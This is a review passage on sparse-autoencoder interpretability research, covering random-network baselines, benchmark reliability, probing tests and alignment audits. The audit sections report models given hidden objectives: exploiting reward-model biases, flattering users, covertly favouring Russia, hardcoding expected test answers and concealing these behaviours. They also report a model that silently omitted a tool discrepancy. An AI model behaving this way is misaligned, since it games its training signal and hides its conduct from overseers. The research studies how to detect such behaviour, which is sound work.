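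Autointerpretability scores turned out to be weak evidence about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025; first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained k-sparse SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 features, then used each description to judge whether tokens marked in a text activated the feature. At the largest model size, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped.

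As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. Scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests that random networks score well because they still turn the same word into a similar vector each time. An SAE can then learn a feature for that word, and a description such as "fires on the word *file*" is easy to write and check. They also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

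In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter noted that all three random-network features sampled in the paper's appendix were single-token features, and said that an SAE trained on a random network would not produce the more complex features found in real models. Another expected features from random networks to look much worse on closer inspection, and blamed the evaluation method for the result. The thread also quotes a similar 2023 test by Bricken and colleagues. Their one-layer model with random weights yielded many single-token features, plus others that fired on arbitrary-looking parts of code or LaTeX and that they could not interpret. They concluded that training had created structure beyond the distribution of tokens.

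Heap and colleagues object to using average interpretability scores as proof that SAE features reflect learned computation, though they do not dispute that some features do. The 2023 paper ran all its methods on the same trained model, so its comparison still supports the narrower claim that SAE directions were easier to describe than the alternatives in most layers. Pythia-70M, the model used for that comparison, also scored noticeably lower with random weights than with trained ones.

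### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. They began with artificial data, as Sharkey and colleagues had in their 2022 interim report, but made the task harder. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a ratio closer to that of modern SAEs, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

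When all features were equally common, a k-sparse SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. Three other recent designs recovered almost none. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features per batch of tokens rather than per token, found 3 of the 3,200. Yet these SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the data, so an SAE can reconstruct data well even when most of its features are wrong. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the k-sparse SAE recovered 43% and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

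The team trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at random values. In the second, training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third kept its encoder fixed at random values. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. "Probing" is the accuracy with which the single best feature detects a concept, such as a text's language. "Editing" measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

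| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs holds only if one picks the best baseline for each measure. The fixed decoder does well on probing and badly on editing, and the nearly fixed decoder does the reverse. Across both models and all the layers they tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Makelov and colleagues had already found that a fixed random decoder did significantly worse than a trained one on the indirect object task.

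Training can also partly align the nearly fixed decoder's random vectors with the model's features. A vector of length 1 that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training could bring it to a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. The encoder, which determines when the feature fires, was trained without restriction. This may be why the nearly fixed version scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

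Korznikov and colleagues' results show that common benchmarks separate good SAEs from poor ones by worryingly small margins. They present their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs. Chanin reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by auditing SAEBench, the standard test suite that supplied the probing and editing measures. Chanin found that two of its other metrics were too unreliable to use, and that the rest varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed.

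### Different features from the same model

If SAEs found the model's own features, two training runs on the same activations should agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, from 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, like those in the 2023 paper, were more consistent than k-sparse ones, although k-sparse SAEs did better on the other tests. Consistent features can still be unfaithful, because an SAE can make the same mistake in every run, as in the example of "the".

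The size of the dictionary matters too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and colleagues, including Sharkey, added features from a large SAE to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller SAE had missed something. Others could only replace features that the smaller SAE already had.

Leask and colleagues found that the features in larger dictionaries were often not basic units. They trained a second SAE to break down the decoder directions of the first. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Because small dictionaries leave features out and large ones contain compounds, no size gives a complete list of indivisible features. This fits the missing knee in the 2023 paper's curves and is much stronger evidence than the curves were. The model may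 still have such a list, but these SAEs did not find it.

### From activations to weights

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review led by Sharkey, argues that the problems with SAEs and related methods go beyond training technique. These methods have large reconstruction errors, and sparsity is an imperfect stand-in for what researchers want from an explanation. They assume that features add up linearly, and they leave the geometric relations between features unexplained. They also break down a network's activations, although the aim is to understand the mechanisms that produce them.

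Bushnaq gives an example of how this last point could make even a perfect SAE fail. A model has directions for 1,000 animals, all lying in a space spanned by 50 attributes such as size and furriness. Some of its circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the size direction to deal with the size of anything, including houses. One can write an activation as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but adding both sums would count everything twice. Whichever description an SAE uses, the circuits that use the other one will look like a tangle of small connections.

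One critic replied that the attributes are the real units in this example and that "elephant" is just a name for a bundle of them. Bushnaq answered that the elephant direction is still special if a circuit reads it, and that a diagram showing only attributes would hide that circuit. The example is hypothetical, and it is an open question how often real models are built this way. Bushnaq proposes finding the circuits first, by decomposing the model's weights, and then seeing which directions they read and write.

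Sharkey and Bushnaq helped develop such a method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, with Dan Braun, a co-author of the interim report, and others. It splits a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights, so the full set leaves nothing out, unlike an SAE's reconstruction. Training favours simple components and solutions that need only a few of them for any one input. The team first tested the method in 2025 on toy models whose structure they already knew, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced a version that is easier to scale the same year. The method still relies on a preference for few and simple components, so it too needs tests of whether the components it finds are the ones the model uses.

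## Tests of whether SAEs are useful in practice

An SAE can help with a task even if it is wrong about the model in places, and it can give convincing descriptions without improving on a simpler tool. Tests of usefulness therefore compare an SAE with a baseline, the method someone would otherwise use, on a task that matters for its own sake. Such tests were rare at first. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (early 2025), listed only three cases where SAEs had helped with such a task and two where they had not. Each of the three successes covered a single example.

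### Probing on 113 datasets

They chose probing as their own test because researchers already use probes to detect things like deception in a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation, so with little training data it may fit accidental patterns. If SAE features match real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to do this.

The study covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page or whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. The main experiments use Gemma 2 9B with SAEs from Gemma Scope. To build an SAE probe, the team ran the training texts through the SAE and picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. They then fitted a logistic regression to those features. The baselines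 were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained on the raw activations.

If researchers try many probes and report the best test score, adding SAE probes can never lower the result. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by using separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, then measuring that method's test score. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. The difference between the two scores is the practical gain from having SAEs available. Where the validation data was unreliable, they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

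| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Best method with and without SAEs | Slightly worse |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 examples | Best method with and without SAEs | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | Best method with and without SAEs | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
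| Test texts unlike the training texts | 8 datasets, some in another language | SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

With plenty of data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. In the harder conditions, it chose one for up to 40. SAE probes therefore often scored best on the validation data, but they did not improve the average test score.

Several early successes disappeared when the team improved the baselines. The probes above used only the last token. When the SAE probes could use features from every token, the share of tasks on which they beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still used only the last token, and when the team let them combine tokens too, the share fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels wrote in a forum post that they had wanted SAEs to win and had been "tricked by promising results" more than once. They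 also found no significant improvement from newer SAE designs, although these reconstruct activations better.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a single task with a clear safety use, detecting whether a chatbot user wants to do harm. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test set included tricks for getting past a chatbot's refusals that were absent from the training data, and harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to repeat a passage in capitals. The team expected SAE probes to do worse than linear probes on familiar prompts but possibly better on unfamiliar ones.

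The linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one SAE feature could not even fit the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. This suggests that the reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent, so choosing better features would not have fully solved the problem.

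SAEs did help the team clean up the data. Using SAE features, the team found that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket, and removed these differences before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues point out that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs, since a linear probe might otherwise have learned the formatting.

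After this project, the team, which had built Gemma Scope, made basic SAE research a lower priority. It kept SAEs as one tool among others, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them. In an exchange that Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, copied to the forum, Nanda explained that the harmful-intent experiment alone had not caused "such a drastic update". Several other applications had also failed, SAEs had known defects such as missing features, and the few successes seemed niche or limited to discovery.

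SAEs did poorly at steering, which means changing what a model writes, for instance by raising the activation of a feature. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 models. Asking for the change in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs did worse than even simple baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues cite another study in which SAE features were less effective than baselines at removing knowledge about biological weapons from a model.

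### Detection and discovery

Marks objected that probing is a poor test of SAEs. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into readable concepts might not give better probes. The experiment tests whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, and that could be false however good the SAE is. Another commenter added that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one in the dataset. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would then do worse than a probe trained on the dataset's labels.

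Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Whichever explanation is correct, a linear probe works better and takes less compute for anyone who wants to screen prompts and has labelled examples. The objections matter more when using the experiment to judge faithfulness.

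They also point out that SAEs can find concepts nobody thought to label, because an SAE, unlike a linear probe, doesn't need labelled examples of the concept it detects. Nanda agreed that most of the interesting applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses. One commenter in the thread compared SAEs to clustering, which can produce useful groupings without any claim that they are the true ones, but questioned whether SAEs lead to better hypotheses than methods that only query the model and need no expensive training.

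Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to discover problems in datasets. One feature picked out ungrammatical sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical in a standard dataset. Other features showed that AI texts ended with a full stop more often than human texts in a dataset for telling the two apart. When the team looked for a baseline, they found that ordinary probes could identify the same problems. But using SAEs was considerably easier because websites such as Neuronpedia already had descriptions of the features.

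Marks expects only about a third of the value of interpretability to come from finding unexpected problems, and more to come from controlling a known concept when no data isolates it. In earlier work, Marks and others studied a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when trained on short biographies. They identified and switched off the SAE features related to gender, without needing examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later worked well too, which Marks took as a sign that the task had been easier than it looked.

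A more recent result in favour of SAEs does include baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match items written in different formal languages. For mathematics in the proof language Lean 4 and three others, the features scored 0.03 to 0.30 higher than raw activations and 0.15 to 0.17 higher than comparing the text directly. But for program code, comparing the text directly scored higher than SAE features in all seven programming languages tested.

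### Audits of models with planted behaviours

An audit for hidden behaviour tests discovery more directly, because the investigators do not know what they are looking for. In 2025 Marks, Cunningham and others at Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden objective. It tried to get high ratings from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases, such as favouring recipes that include chocolate. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. They used SAEs along with other techniques, including provoking the model into behaviour that revealed the objective and searching its training data.

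This showed that SAEs can be part of a successful audit, but not how much they added. Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning, without an SAE, had also been a good baseline. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These figures are for the whole set of tools, not for SAEs alone.

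In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much each tool helps an investigator find behaviours planted in a model. Ewart was one of the 2023 paper's three joint first authors. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. Some versions flatter the user, and others subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated every target 16 times with each tool.

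With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. (An earlier summary gives about 37%, from before the team corrected a fault in some of the targets and repeated the experiments.) The best tool raised the rate to 58.0%. This tool used a second language model to write many openings for ordinary texts, which the target then continued outside the chat format. SAEs and one other interpretability tool provided little benefit on any type of target.

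This result applies to a particular SAE tool, which worked as follows:

1. The team ran each target on 50 fixed, general prompts and recorded its activations at layer 50.
2. An SAE that the company Goodfire had trained for the original Llama model gave the 50 most active features at each token, with descriptions.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features about syntax and other low-level properties.
4. It then scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme, and dropped tokens that scored below 0.4.
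5. The investigator received the resulting list.

The investigator could not run the SAE on prompts of its own choosing, which is a serious limitation because many of the behaviours appear only in particular situations that a general prompt may not create. The SAE may also have lacked features for anything the targets learned after Goodfire trained it. Sheshadri and colleagues say further work on how agents use the tools could improve the results.

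SAEs did help a lot in one case, where the target had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation from documents describing that behaviour. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked follow-up questions about policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. With each of three other tools, it succeeded 14 or 15 times on the same target.

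In another case, the agent missed a useful clue from the SAE. The target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE list included a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same list, so the failure was partly the agent's.

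### Newer tools and current use

More recent tools produce a description in ordinary language instead of a list of features. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. They then trained a small set of extra weights that makes such a model describe its own behaviour, and these weights also work on models they were not trained with. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with these weights, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that reads the model's internals. The lead over prompting may be smaller, since prompting reached 58.0% in the revised AuditBench results.

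Anthropic's natural language autoencoder is closer to an SAE. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two modified copies of the language model. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as in the 2023 paper, but a written description replaces the list of active features. Kantamneni, a joint first author, also led the probing study with Engels.

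Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested SAEs and a natural language autoencoder on the model with the hidden objective. In the earlier work with agents, SAEs had helped only when their training data included the documents that taught the model about reward-model biases, which suggested that they were mainly a complicated way to search those documents. The new experiment therefore trained both autoencoders on general text. SAEs did not reliably improve the agents' success with any combination of tools. They revealed single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. The natural language autoencoder did reveal that idea, and agents using it could find the objective without access to the training data. However, it had an advantage because it started as a copy of the altered model and so already contained some knowledge of the documents.

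Anthropic also used the new tool in safety audits before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt, but not the answer, into English.

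In the Opus 4.6 work, the team still used SAE features to check what the new tool suggested. In one test, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the team had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The new tool's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The team then drew an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91, which was active before the code tool ran, contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92.

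Such checks are needed because the natural language descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. The team trusts the general themes more, especially when they recur over several tokens. It found that SAE features mostly agreed with the descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) questions whether the descriptions explain a model's behaviour at all. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used SAEs to find features that control emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to misbehave much more widely. Sheshadri and colleagues cite this as an example of SAEs exposing the source of a problem, though their benchmark shows how hard it is for an agent to do the same without knowing what to look for.
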